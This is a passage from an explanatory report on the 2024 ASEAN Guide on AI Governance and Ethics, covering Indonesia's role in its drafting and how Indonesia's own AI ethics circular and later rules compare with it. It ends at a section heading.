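# Indonesia and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

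## What is the ASEAN guide, and what does it ask of companies and governments?

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental bloc that decides by consensus. In early 2024 it had ten members, of which Indonesia was the most populous. Timor-Leste has since joined. ASEAN has no parliament and cannot make law, so each member writes its own rules and regional policy is advisory. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the 2024 guide) is also advisory. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it on 2 February 2024 at their yearly meeting, ADGMIN. The guide sets out how companies should assess and control the artificial intelligence they build or use, and what governments might do to help.

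### Origin and scope

The idea for the guide goes back to the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025 (ASEAN, 2021), which set out some 37 "enabling actions" under eight desired outcomes. Enabling Action 2.7 called on members to adopt a common policy that would offer only "best practice guidance" on the governance and ethics of AI and on the radio spectrum and technology for the internet of things (networked devices such as sensors). The action comes under the outcome for broadband infrastructure, near actions on submarine cables and the carbon footprint of telecoms operators. The masterplan devotes two sentences to the AI half of the action, on the need for consumers to trust AI, and omits the action from its timetable for high-importance items.

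ASEAN's members agreed in February 2023 to write the guide, according to *ASEAN's New Dilemma*, a paper by the economist Kristina Fong (2023) for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Singapore then led the drafting. The drafters cite as earlier examples Singapore's own Model AI Governance Framework and the 2019 recommendation on AI by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also drew on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. None of the four is binding. The EU guidelines are separate from the EU's AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating at the time.

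The guide covers "traditional AI", meaning systems that predict, recommend or decide. It applies to commercial and dual-use technology but not to purely military systems. Generative AI, which ASEAN (2025) distinguishes by its use of large datasets to produce content, got its own supplement a year later. The guide doesn't exclude generative AI entirely, since one of its six case studies describes how Singapore's government vets products built on large language models.

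The guide assigns duties to developers, which design, code or produce AI systems, and to deployers, which use AI systems they have built or bought. Most of its advice is for deployers.

### Seven principles and a company framework

| Principle | What companies should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI is in use, for what purpose and on what data, and give reasons for its decisions in terms they can follow |
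| Fairness and equity | Train on representative data, test regularly for bias and correct what the tests find |
| Security and safety | Assess risks before deployment and defend the system against attacks such as tampering with its training data |
| Human-centricity | Design for people's benefit, avoid manipulative interfaces and consider the effect on jobs |
| Privacy and data governance | Obey data protection law, establish consent or another legal basis, and collect no more data than necessary |
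| Accountability and integrity | Answer for what the system decides, and document and correct errors |
| Robustness and reliability | Test that the system gives consistent results and copes with unexpected inputs |

The guide has a four-part framework for putting these principles into practice. Under internal governance, a company makes particular staff responsible for AI and may set up an ethics board, with members from law, technology and other fields, to rule on riskier projects. ASEAN acknowledges that a board may be too burdensome for small firms, which can focus on managing the risks instead.

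The second part covers how much humans take part in decisions and includes the risk method described below. Operations management, the longest part, follows a system through five stages: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, modelling, analysing outcomes, and deployment with monitoring. At the data stage, for instance, developers check for six kinds of bias, including training data that represent the population poorly and seemingly harmless data that act as a proxy for a protected trait such as race.

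The last part, on communication, says that a company should tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, give them a channel for complaints, and provide human review where a fully automated decision may affect them significantly. The company should also consider offering an opt-out, though it may weigh that against the cost of running two systems in parallel.

### Assessing risk and choosing the human's role

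The risk assessment runs roughly as follows.

1. The deployer writes down what the system is for and checks that purpose against the principles and the company's own values.
2. It asks how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach and how likely it is.
3. It places the system on a two-by-two grid, with the probability of harm on one axis and the severity on the other. What counts as harm varies by sector; relevant factors include people's livelihoods, their privacy, the integrity of markets and whether anyone can undo the damage.
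4. It assigns a level of risk: minimal, medium or high.
5. It picks a level of human involvement to match, keeps a record of the reasoning, and repeats the exercise as the system changes.

The guide describes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can step in, like a driver who keeps their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. With the human out of the loop, the system acts alone and nobody can override it, as when a shopping site recommends products.

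A hospital might want software to predict cardiac arrest. A patient could die if the prediction is wrong, so severity is high and the system is classed as high-risk even if it rarely errs. The doctor therefore stays in the loop and makes the diagnosis. To do that properly, the doctor has to see which factors, such as age or blood pressure, drove the prediction. ASEAN warns here of "rubber stamping", where a person who has seen a system be right many times starts to click "approve" without looking.

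An annex supplies about forty questions for the risk assessment, adapted from a Singaporean self-assessment form, but most of the judgement still rests with the company. On the guide's four-square grid, a system that is low on both severity and probability carries minimal risk, and one that is high on severity "and/or" probability carries high risk. Read literally, this leaves no square for medium risk. A deployer may also consider whether human involvement is feasible at all. The guide gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as cases where a human in the loop would not work, though a fault in either can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts.

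### What governments should do, and what "voluntary" means

The guide's recommendations to governments are mostly about building capacity. The five at national level are to train workers and students, support AI start-ups and the supply of data to them, fund research, promote software tools that help firms apply the guide, and educate the public about AI's benefits and dangers. The five headings do not include a recommendation for an AI law or regulator.

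At the regional level, ASEAN proposed forming a working group of officials from every member state, adapting the guide to generative AI, and compiling case studies. Officials soon set up the Working group on AI Governance, in March 2024, according to slides from Development Asia (2026).

The ASEAN guide is soft law, meaning published norms without legal sanction. Member states, developers and deployers are to apply it "on voluntary basis", and it "does not replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws". A company in Jakarta or Manila can ignore the guide without breaking any rule, and following it does not exempt the company from its country's data protection act. The guide sets no penalties and names no supervisor. The working group's suggested duties are to develop tools, support policy and keep the guide up to date, and it has no power to inspect companies or hear complaints. The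 oversight described in the guide is internal, carried out by a firm's own managers and ethics board.

### The 2023 draft and the contrast with the EU

ASEAN calls the guide business-friendly in a bulletin for companies (ASEAN, 2024), and the label also appears in the title of an ASEAN Magazine article, *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*. The guide's provisions support that description. Companies rate their own risks and may keep confidential how their fraud detectors and trading algorithms work. The governments' role includes providing grants, training subsidies and free public data.

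In October 2023, before the guide was public, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described a confidential draft that officials were sending to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for comment. The draft told companies to take cultural differences into account and left the specifics of risk assessment to them and to local regulators. It prescribed no category of unacceptable risk. EU officials had toured Asian capitals earlier that year to win support for their own approach, and Reuters called the draft a setback for them.

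The term "unacceptable risk" comes from the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into classes and bans the worst. The Act also imposes compliance duties and provides for enforcement. *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, describes what ASEAN offers instead as "regional best practice guidance". The final guide kept the draft's approach. One Asia Lawyers (2026), a law firm, found that it neither prohibits any class of system nor defines which systems count as high-risk. Two companies with the same product can therefore follow the guide's method and reach different conclusions about its risk.

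ASEAN and the EU differ less in their AI principles than in their AI laws. A European Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the EU was not seeking full harmonisation and cared more that the underlying principles be similar. On paper they are, since the ASEAN guide draws partly on the EU's ethics guidelines.

### The dispute over voluntary rules

The best argument for a voluntary guide is that the countries it has to serve differ so much. According to figures Fong assembled in 2023, Singapore had about 128,000 secure internet servers per million people, while Myanmar had 14. In Brunei 98 per cent of people used the internet, compared with 44 per cent in Myanmar. Only six of the ten members had an AI strategy. Laws on speech and content differ just as widely. Thailand, for example, forbids criticism of its monarchy, which affects what an AI system may recommend or write there. In *From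 Paper to Practice* (2024), published after the guide was endorsed, Fong concluded that with such differences and no common legislature, anything more ambitious "would miss the mark". Fong also saw value in a common minimum set of safeguards, because AI services cross borders even without shared rules.

Others defend the light touch as good for growth. LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024), a blog article, argues that this approach gives companies more freedom to experiment and could help innovation in the long run. Senior officials in three member states told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone understood the technology's harms and benefits. Technology executives added that local laws were already complex enough. These are forecasts, some from people with a stake in the outcome, and nobody had results to support them when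 the guide came out. LawTech.Asia argues more modestly that copying the EU, China or the United States would be neither appropriate nor sufficient for the region, and that the ASEAN guides give governments something local to build national frameworks on.

The guide cannot bind anyone because ASEAN has no legislative power. But even a non-binding text can list practices that members should forbid, and this one lists none. UNESCO's members rejected the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance in their 2021 recommendation, which the ASEAN drafters had available. The guide's national recommendations also don't mention legislation, though every member is free to pass it. These omissions were choices, and a preference for innovation probably explains them better than the lack of legislative power that ASEAN's defenders sometimes cite.

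Fong supports the approach overall but warns that the flexibility of a voluntary guide could make it ineffective. Members that had written national guidelines were already struggling to implement them, let alone enforce them. Fong also wanted more attention to what happens after harm occurs, such as legal recourse for people whose intellectual property an AI system has infringed. Fong's final objection is the cost of compliance. Large firms spend more in total, but the smallest firms spend more per employee because they cannot spread the cost of tools and may have to hire consultants. This objection would also apply to a binding law, though a small firm can decline to follow a guide.

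Large American technology companies had a confidential draft of the guide more than three months before ministers endorsed it. Fong writes that the drafters consulted member states, ASEAN's dialogue partners (outside governments with formal ties to the bloc) and industry, but does not list civil-society groups. Early access does not prove that the companies influenced the guide. Reuters reports no changes that a company requested, only that an IBM executive was pleased the draft resembled a voluntary American framework. But the companies had a chance to object to any obligations they would face, and neither account records a comparable opportunity for the people subject to their decisions.

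Evidence on uptake is mixed, and it concerns governments more than companies. Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, which Fong wrote in February 2026, surveys ASEAN members two years after the guide's release. The clearest success is Brunei, which had no AI policy before it issued a voluntary guide in 2025 that cited ASEAN's as a key source. Vietnam instead passed a binding AI law in December 2025, to take effect in phases from March 2026. The law has fewer risk classes than the EU's AI Act. Thailand is drafting a law that initially used the EU's Act as a template. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar still had no national AI strategy.

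Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no personal data protection law in force either. The 2024 guide's privacy principle relies on national data law, which leaves a central gap in the guide for companies in those countries.

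## What part did Indonesia play in drafting and endorsing the guide?

Singapore led the drafting of the 2024 guide. It consulted Indonesia and the other member states, and all ten endorsed the result. There is no known public record of Indonesia doing anything more specific, such as commenting on the draft, proposing a clause or expressing a reservation.

### Singapore's lead and the timetable

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the country's digital industries, led the guide's development, according to its web page *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. IMDA, which now chairs that group of officials, says the work involved "extensive consultations" with ASEAN's member states, its dialogue and development partners, and technology companies. It mentions the member states only as a group and does not single out Indonesia's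 contribution.

Reporting from the time supports IMDA's claim about its own part. The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023), a Reuters dispatch from that June, cites three people who said that Singapore was leading the talks. Drafting was under way by then, four months after the ministers' decision of February 2023. One official thought the guide could be finished towards the end of the year, and another expected an announcement at the digital ministers' meeting in early 2024. Singapore was due to chair that meeting, and a spokesman for its communications ministry said it would develop the guide with the other members in that capacity.

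Reuters reported that officials had sent the confidential draft to technology companies by October 2023. ASEAN's senior digital officials met on 30–31 January 2024, and the ministers endorsed the guide at their own meeting on 1–2 February, about a year after the process began.

The finished text also reflects Singapore's leading role. Its examples of what governments can offer companies are often Singaporean, such as the AI Verify testing tool, a guide to redesigning jobs around AI, and a professional certificate in AI ethics. Three of the six case studies come from Singapore, and two of those describe government projects. Indonesia's only case study is about a private company.

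### Indonesia while the guide was being written

Reuters could not immediately reach the Indonesian government, among others, for comment in June 2023. Its sources included officials from three Southeast Asian countries, none of them named, and they declined to describe the draft because the ASEAN process was confidential. That confidentiality makes the lack of public Indonesian comments on the draft hard to interpret. Kominfo, Indonesia's communications ministry, may have sent Singapore detailed comments that neither side published, or it may have sent none.

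Kominfo did publicise its dealings with Singapore. In 2023 the communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, met Singapore's ambassador, Kwok Fook Seng, to prepare for the digital ministers' meeting. Kwok passed on an invitation from Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo. According to OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology, Budi Arie listed personal data protection, data security and digital economic development as issues to deal with, and was interested in how Singapore handles harmful content online. Its report doesn't mention AI. ANTARA, Indonesia's national news agency, also presented the meeting as a discussion of the digital economy.

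Officials from the two countries met again that October, when the companies had the draft guide. ANTARA's *Indonesia, Singapore discuss 6 digital transformation issues* does not list AI among the topics. Short news reports leave a lot out, so this is weak evidence that the two governments didn't discuss AI, but better evidence that Kominfo was not trying to publicize the guide in 2023.

In January 2024 the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, spoke publicly about the ministry's own circular on AI ethics, signed on 19 December 2023, and the regulation that might follow it. His remarks appeared less than two weeks before the ministers met in Singapore, but VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* records no reference to the ASEAN guide.

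### Who went to Singapore, and what they said

All ten members attended the ministers' meeting, according to *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group. The Indonesian official named in news reports is Mira Tayyiba, then Kominfo's secretary general, its most senior civil servant. Tayyiba and the foreign ministry's director for ASEAN economic cooperation attended the ministers' session with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, according to OpenGov Asia's *Indonesia* (2024). Indonesia supported an ASEAN-ITU work plan on digital access there.

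Tayyiba also spoke at the gala dinner on 1 February about the ASEAN Digital Awards, where Indonesian start-ups had won two golds, a silver and two bronzes. SEAToday's *Indonesia Win Five Awards at ASEAN Digital Awards 2024* (2024) reports that Tayyiba credited the wins to a Kominfo programme for new digital firms. Kominfo then issued a press statement on the same theme, which ANTARA quotes in *Kemenangan RI di ADA 2024 bukti sukses program startup digital* (roughly, "Indonesia's win at the awards proves the success of the digital start-up programme").

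None of these reports names the head of Indonesia's delegation. Minister Budi Arie was invited, but it is unclear whether he attended in person. *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024), a release from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), also does not name Indonesia's representative at the senior officials' meeting. According to the release, Singapore's ministry and Kominfo signed a bilateral memorandum of understanding on digital cooperation that week, which was separate from the guide.

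Kominfo is not known to have issued a statement welcoming the guide when ministers endorsed it. By contrast, the transport and communications ministry of Brunei, a much smaller member that also had no lead role in the drafting, told the local press about the endorsement. Borneo Bulletin's *Brunei's digital initiatives outlined at regional meet* reported it alongside two ASEAN projects that Brunei was leading. Kominfo apparently considered the awards more newsworthy that week, but this doesn't show whether it liked the guide.

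The closest thing to an Indonesian explanation came four months later, in June 2024, when a Kominfo representative spoke at a meeting the ASEAN Secretariat held in Jakarta to promote the guide to businesses. A representative of MyDigital, a Malaysian government body, also spoke, and ASEAN summarises their views together. The two said that most members had chosen voluntary rules that apply across all sectors because governments were still learning how widely AI was used in different industries, and for what. They also said that governments lacked technical capacity and had few staff with AI expertise.

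These remarks show that Kominfo was willing to defend the voluntary approach in public, but not that it argued for that approach in 2023, when the drafters were choosing it. The summary also paraphrases two governments together, so it is impossible to tell which points were Indonesia's.

### What endorsement commits a member to

ASEAN decides by consensus, so Indonesia could have blocked the guide. Its endorsement shows at least that it found the text acceptable, but not that it wrote any of it. Endorsement also carries few practical commitments.

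ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2024) records that the ministers "endorsed" the guide as ASEAN's approach to governing AI and as a practical tool for deploying it. The statement uses the same verb for a one-year work plan with the ITU, so endorsement here means approval well short of signing a treaty.

The other document, ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), goes slightly further. The ministers agreed to strengthen trust in the digital economy "through the adoption of regional guidelines, common principles, and frameworks", listing the AI guide first among nine examples. The others include model contract clauses for moving data across borders and best-practice guides for 5G networks. "Adoption" is the strongest word in either document, but the ministers did not specify who was to adopt the guide, by what date or in what legal form. They also did not require members that took no action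 to report this. The guide itself is milder still and only encourages local authorities to refer to it when they make policy.

Outsiders were not entirely sure which word to use either, and a speech that the ITU published describes the guide as "adopted/endorsed just yesterday". The distinction has some practical importance because a government that adopts a guide would normally turn it into national policy or instruct its agencies to use it, whereas one that endorses a guide has approved it as a regional reference. Indonesia endorsed the guide in February 2024. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* concluded that the guide's effect in every member state would depend on how closely the government drew on it in its national strategy.

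Both documents carry the heading "Endorsed as of 31 January 2023", evidently a mistake for 2024. The senior officials' meeting ended on 31 January 2024, so the delegations had probably settled the wording before the ministers met. If Indonesia asked for changes, it most likely did so in the previous months, through exchanges between officials that are not public.

### Did Indonesia's 2023 chairmanship matter?

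There is little evidence that Indonesia influenced the guide, though it is reasonable to suspect some influence. Indonesia held ASEAN's rotating chair in 2023, for almost the whole period in which Singapore was drafting the guide, and the chair hosts the leaders' summits and has a large say in their agenda.

The chair of the ASEAN digital ministers' meeting rotates separately from the chair of ASEAN. In 2024, Laos chaired ASEAN while Singapore chaired the digital ministers. Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, but Singapore handed the digital ministers' chair to Thailand that January (MDDI, *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting*, 2025). Singapore linked its work on the guide to its turn as chair of the digital ministers. The idea for the guide came from the 2021 digital masterplan, before Indonesia's chairmanship.

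Other parts of the digital ministers' work do reflect Indonesia's year as ASEAN chair. The preamble to the Singapore Declaration cites a leaders' declaration on ASEAN as an "Epicentrum of Growth", Indonesia's slogan for the year, and the start of talks on a regional digital economy agreement. Bali Pod's *Indonesia, Singapore Cooperate on Digital Economy*, relying on ANTARA, reports that those talks began under Indonesia's chairmanship. The ministers also named the AI guide in the declaration but did not connect it to Indonesia's chairmanship.

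Individual members get credit when they lead something. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*, Teo (2024) thanked Indonesia for a project on rural logistics but did not credit it with a leading part in the AI guide, as chair or otherwise. The speech would have been an obvious place to do so. Indonesia may still have played a less visible role, such as keeping the guide on schedule or raising AI among the leaders, but there is no known evidence that it did.

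### The Indonesian material in the text

One of the two pieces of Indonesian material in the guide is a mention of the country's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022. It appears under the privacy principle, in a list of six national laws that also covers Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The guide gives only the law's name and year. Any drafter could have added the reference from public sources, so it is not a sign of Indonesian input. A company in Jakarta can use it to identify which statute it has to obey when it follows the guide's advice on personal data.

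The other is a two-page case study of Gojek, a Jakarta company whose app offers more than 20 services, including payments, in several Southeast Asian countries. Gojek uses AI to match drivers with orders, make maps and detect fraud, but the case study is about a more modest system that decides which customers receive promotional discounts. The system looks for users who would use the app more if given a discount, gives them priority, and estimates the campaign's cost to keep it within budget.

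Most of the case study illustrates the operations management part of the framework. Before Gojek releases a new version of a model, it tests the model on a fixed set of data against benchmarks chosen in advance. Because the data and conditions stay the same, Gojek can measure how much the outputs vary between versions, and it deploys the model only if the variation is within a set threshold. Customers are not exposed to the model during this testing. After release, Gojek tracks the model's performance continuously. A fall in accuracy can be a sign of "model drift", where customers' behaviour has moved away from the data the model learned from, and Gojek then takes steps to correct it.

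The case study also briefly covers internal governance. Gojek's data scientists build the model, retrain it weekly and recommend how to divide users between the normal rollout and experiments. Campaign managers set the discounts, budgets and final split, and they alert the data scientists if the model's performance seems to change.

The example is weaker on communication with stakeholders. Gojek counts customers' responses to promotions as "implicit feedback", inferring from their behaviour whether an offer was relevant. The case study mentions neither a notice that AI is in use nor a channel for complaints, both of which the guide recommends. It also has no example of assessing risk or deciding how involved a human should be, although two other companies in the annex, Aboitiz and EY, provide one. Matching drivers with orders would have been a harder test of the framework because it affects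 people's incomes, whereas a badly aimed discount does little harm.

In the case study, Gojek describes its own practice, and ASEAN reports no outside check on that description. The case study is evidence that an Indonesian company was willing to appear in the guide, but not that the Indonesian government helped write it. Gojek may have been included through the consultations with industry, but there is no public account of how this happened.

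## How do Indonesia's own AI ethics rules compare with the guide?

Indonesia's communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, signed Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence about six weeks before ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the guide, so the circular cannot have implemented the finished text. The two documents contain similar values, but the guide also explains how a company should apply them, which the circular mostly leaves to the company.

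Both came after Indonesia's national AI strategy for 2020–2045, which made ethics and policy one of its focus areas and called for AI in keeping with Pancasila, the state philosophy. *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, an article by the Jakarta law firm HBT, treats the circular as the start of regulation to carry out that strategy.

### What the circular asks

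The circular builds on a 2021 ministerial licensing regulation that required companies registered under business code 62015, for AI-based programming, to adopt an internal policy on data and AI ethics. It gives those companies guidance on writing the policy. An earlier draft covered only these companies, but the final version also addresses public and private electronic system operators that do AI programming, including government agencies and companies that run online services.

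The circular defines AI as a form of programming that processes and analyses data precisely, which according to HBT is broader than the definitions used by the EU, Australia or Singapore. Its definition of implementing AI includes research, development, marketing and use. But the circular addresses organisations that do AI programming, so it is unclear how far it applies to a company that only buys a finished system. Most of the ASEAN guide's advice is for such companies.

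*The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a note by Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, another Indonesian law firm, says the circular has "really only one key requirement". Companies must write and follow internal AI ethics guidelines that take account of nine values.

| Value in the circular | What it asks | Closest principle in the ASEAN guide |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Consider equality, justice and the common good | Fairness and equity |
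| Humanity | Protect human rights, social relations, beliefs and opinions | Human-centricity |
| Safety | Keep users and data secure, and put users' rights first | Security and safety |
| Accessibility | Give all users an equal right to the technology | None |
| Transparency | Be open about the data used, to prevent misuse | Transparency and explainability (in part) |
| Credibility and accountability | Make sure the public can trust what AI produces, and answer for it | Accountability and integrity |
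| Personal data protection | Obey data protection law | Privacy and data governance |
| Environmental sustainability | Weigh the effects on people, the environment and other living things | None |
| Intellectual property | Respect intellectual property law | None |

Only the circular lists accessibility, sustainability and intellectual property as separate values, though a company could treat equal access as part of the guide's fairness principle. Explainability and robustness appear only in the guide. The circular's transparency value concerns the data a system uses, not the reasons for a particular decision, and its safety value doesn't include testing whether a system can handle unexpected inputs.

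The value on intellectual property adds little by itself, because it refers companies to existing law. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners noted that Indonesian law did not make clear whether developers may train AI on other people's work, who counts as the author of what it generates, or who owns the result. A planned copyright law may resolve some of these questions. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's planned copyright law puts Google, AI platforms on notice* (2026), it could make Indonesia the first country in Southeast Asia to cover AI in its copyright statute.

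The circular also makes companies responsible for using AI to support innovation and problem-solving, preventing racism and harm to people, and complying with any later AI regulation. AI must not be the sole basis for certain policies and decisions, but the two law firms translate this provision differently. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' version covers decisions that involve "human livelihood", while HBT's covers decisions "concerning humanity", which is vaguer and could be narrower.

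### Soft regulation without sanctions

A circular letter is not an official form of regulation in Indonesian law. The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners says such a letter binds only its addressees, and the ministry acknowledged that it had no real power to enforce this one until Indonesia had a binding AI regulation. The circular's legal status has not changed since. A list by the law firm Morrison Foerster that includes rules from June 2026 still describes it as a nonbinding, interim national framework.

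The ethics requirements may be enforceable indirectly. A senior ministry official suggested using Article 40A of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, Indonesia's main internet statute, against companies that ignore them. The article lets the government order operators to adjust their systems or take other specific action to promote a fair, accountable and safe digital ecosystem, and operators must comply. The wording is broad enough to cover many AI systems, but the official's suggestion is weak evidence that the ministry would use the article this way.

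The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, called the circular "soft regulation" that could guide companies and become a basis for stronger rules later, VOI reported in January 2024. He also said the government could handle AI misuse under the internet statute, the Personal Data Protection Law and the Copyright Law, with the circular as a complement. On his account, penalties come from these general laws, and the circular describes good conduct. Wahyudi Djafar, then head of the Indonesian digital-rights group ELSAM, supported starting with ethics and moving in stages to policy and technical standards.

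### Did ASEAN's draft influence the circular?

No known source shows that Kominfo's AI ethics circular borrowed from the ASEAN guide. Kominfo officials could have read the draft guide and borrowed from it, since Singapore consulted the member states in 2023. But Indonesia's 2021 licensing rule is enough to explain the circular, because it required companies to write ethics policies without giving them a model.

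The similar values are also weak evidence of borrowing. HBT found the circular's values broadly similar to those of the EU, Australia and Singapore, and noted only that ASEAN had just issued its guide. The circular's nine values also omit explainability and robustness. If the ASEAN draft had the same principles as the final guide, a ministry working closely from it would probably have kept at least one of them.

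### The two texts side by side

| | ASEAN's 2024 guide | Indonesia's 2023 circular |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary regional guidance without sanctions | Ministerial circular without sanctions of its own; the ministry may have other powers under the internet statute |
| Addressees | Developers and deployers in all member states, with recommendations to governments | AI programming businesses, and public and private operators of electronic systems that do AI programming |
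| Principles | Seven, including explainability and robustness | Nine, including accessibility, sustainability and intellectual property |
| Risk method | The company grades severity and probability, then chooses controls to match | No comparable procedure for grading risk |
| Human oversight | Three levels, from a person who decides to a system that acts alone | AI must not be the sole basis for certain important decisions |
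| Generative AI | Mostly outside its scope; ASEAN added a supplement in 2025 | No separate rules, but a broad definition of AI and a mention of content creation for social media |

The guide is more useful than the circular to a company deciding what to do next. HBT similarly found Singapore's principles "more focused and practical" than Indonesia's, and the ASEAN guide takes much of its method from Singapore. The circular is firmer on one point, because it rules out AI as the sole decision-maker in some cases, whereas the guide lets a company decide how much human involvement a system needs based on its own risk assessment.

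### An example: a lender that scores borrowers with AI

Suppose a company that makes small loans through an app uses an AI system to score applicants and automatically reject anyone below a cut-off. The system rejects a street vendor because it was trained on the records of salaried workers and treats irregular income as a sign of risk.

Under the ASEAN guide, the lender should have looked for this problem before launch by checking whether its training data represented the people likely to apply. It should also have graded the risk. A wrongful refusal can damage someone's livelihood, so a careful lender would probably rate the severity as high and have a person make the final decision. The vendor should be told that AI was involved and why it rejected the application, and should be able to complain and ask for human review. But another lender could reason that small loans do little harm,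 rate the system as low-risk and let it decide alone. The EU's approach leaves less room for that choice, since HBT notes that the draft AI Act named credit scoring as an example of a use that could attract strict rules.

The circular has no risk grades, so if a loan counts as a matter of livelihood, the automatic rejection conflicts with the ban on AI as sole decision-maker, however small the loan. If the provision covers only decisions "concerning humanity", the lender has a better defence. The circular also calls for openness about data, but its values do not include giving the vendor reasons for the rejection. A clerk who approves every score without checking it might satisfy the circular's wording, although the ASEAN guide warns against this kind of "rubber stamping".

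The financial regulator, OJK, fills some of these gaps. In December 2023 it published an ethics guide for financial technology companies, written with four industry associations. Under OJK's guide, AI should follow Pancasila, benefit consumers, be fair, accountable and explainable, and withstand cyberattacks. Another 37 factors support these principles. The lender should be able to explain its use of AI from input to output. It should also avoid discrimination caused by unsuitable datasets, which closely fits the vendor's case.

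Assegaf Hamzah & Partners describes OJK's position on human oversight as a human "in the loop", while HBT describes it as a human "on the loop". In the ASEAN guide's terms, the first means that an employee makes each decision, and the second that an employee supervises a system that makes them. The difference in cost is large for a lender with thousands of applications a day.

OJK's guide is closer to ASEAN's than the circular is, because it covers both explainability and robustness. However, its known models come from outside ASEAN. According to HBT, OJK studied the OECD's AI principles and the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, among other guidelines. ASEAN's drafters also drew on the OECD, which may explain much of the resemblance.

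A bank making the same loan would consult OJK's April 2025 guidance on AI in banking. It covers accountability, human oversight, cybersecurity, and risks from models and data, and OJK calls it a minimum benchmark for the sector, according to Morrison Foerster. Indonesia has no dedicated AI regulator, but sector regulators like OJK can punish companies that break the laws and regulations they oversee. They usually begin with a warning letter, according to an article on Conventus Law, a legal news site.

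The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 gives the vendor more definite rules. Article 10 lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal consequences or affect them significantly. Article 34 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and its examples include such automated decisions and the systematic scoring of individuals. The law also treats personal financial data as a specially protected category. Breaches of some duties, including the impact assessment, can bring fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue.

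The statute allows a lender to reject the vendor automatically if the lender has done the assessment and deals properly with objections. On Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' reading, this makes the statute more permissive than the circular. But the vendor can invoke the statute against the lender, and neither the circular nor the ASEAN guide creates a comparable right.

### The slow move towards binding rules

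The government intended to follow the circular with stronger rules. By early 2024 Kominfo was planning a ministerial regulation on AI, while the national research agency, BRIN, was drafting a presidential regulation, which the president issues without a vote in parliament. On 14 January 2025 the new communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government would finish drafting an AI regulation within three months, as Juwita reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025). The ministry, by then renamed Komdigi, missed that target and later aimed for the third quarter of 2025.

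Indonesia adopted narrower binding rules sooner. A Komdigi regulation that took effect in October 2025 requires AI programming companies to have internal policies on data and AI ethics, meet competency requirements and report to the ministry every year on data management, security and governance. A Trade Ministry regulation of June 2026 requires online sellers to tell consumers when AI generates, displays or recommends goods. E-commerce platforms must also keep AI controls in proportion to risk and offer a way to complain or have AI-generated information corrected. Morrison Foerster lists both regulations as binding, and the trade rules require one industry to follow several practices that the ASEAN guide only recommends.

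Komdigi drafted two presidential regulations for AI in general, one on ethics and one containing a national roadmap for 2026–2029. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that by late June 2026 the ministry had sent both to the State Secretariat, which processes regulations for the president's signature. The roadmap is for ministries and regional governments. It aims to grow the economy through AI, especially in the president's priority programmes, according to *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026). Those programmes include a US$15 billion free-meal scheme.

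The ethics draft would set broad principles, but its detailed requirements for companies are unclear. In Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026), Hafid described the coming framework as a "broad umbrella regulation" from which each sector could derive its own rules. The framework prioritizes ten areas, including health, education and finance. If the ethics regulation follows that plan, the street vendor's protection will still depend mostly on OJK. It is also unclear whether the draft cites the ASEAN guide.

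Hafid said that the ministry had consulted several American technology companies and adjusted the draft before it went to the State Secretariat, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). Juwita's report that month described the government as under pressure from the industry. Together, the two accounts make it likely that the industry had some influence on the draft, but they don't show which provisions the ministry changed or whether the changes weakened them.

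Hafid was aiming for release in 2026. In October the government was still preparing the ethics rules and the roadmap, according to Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) ("Indonesia prepares AI ethics rules and national roadmap"). President Prabowo Subianto is not known to have signed either draft by early December, almost two years after the three-month promise. In November the ministry was also preparing regulation against attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026).

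### A statute or lighter rules?

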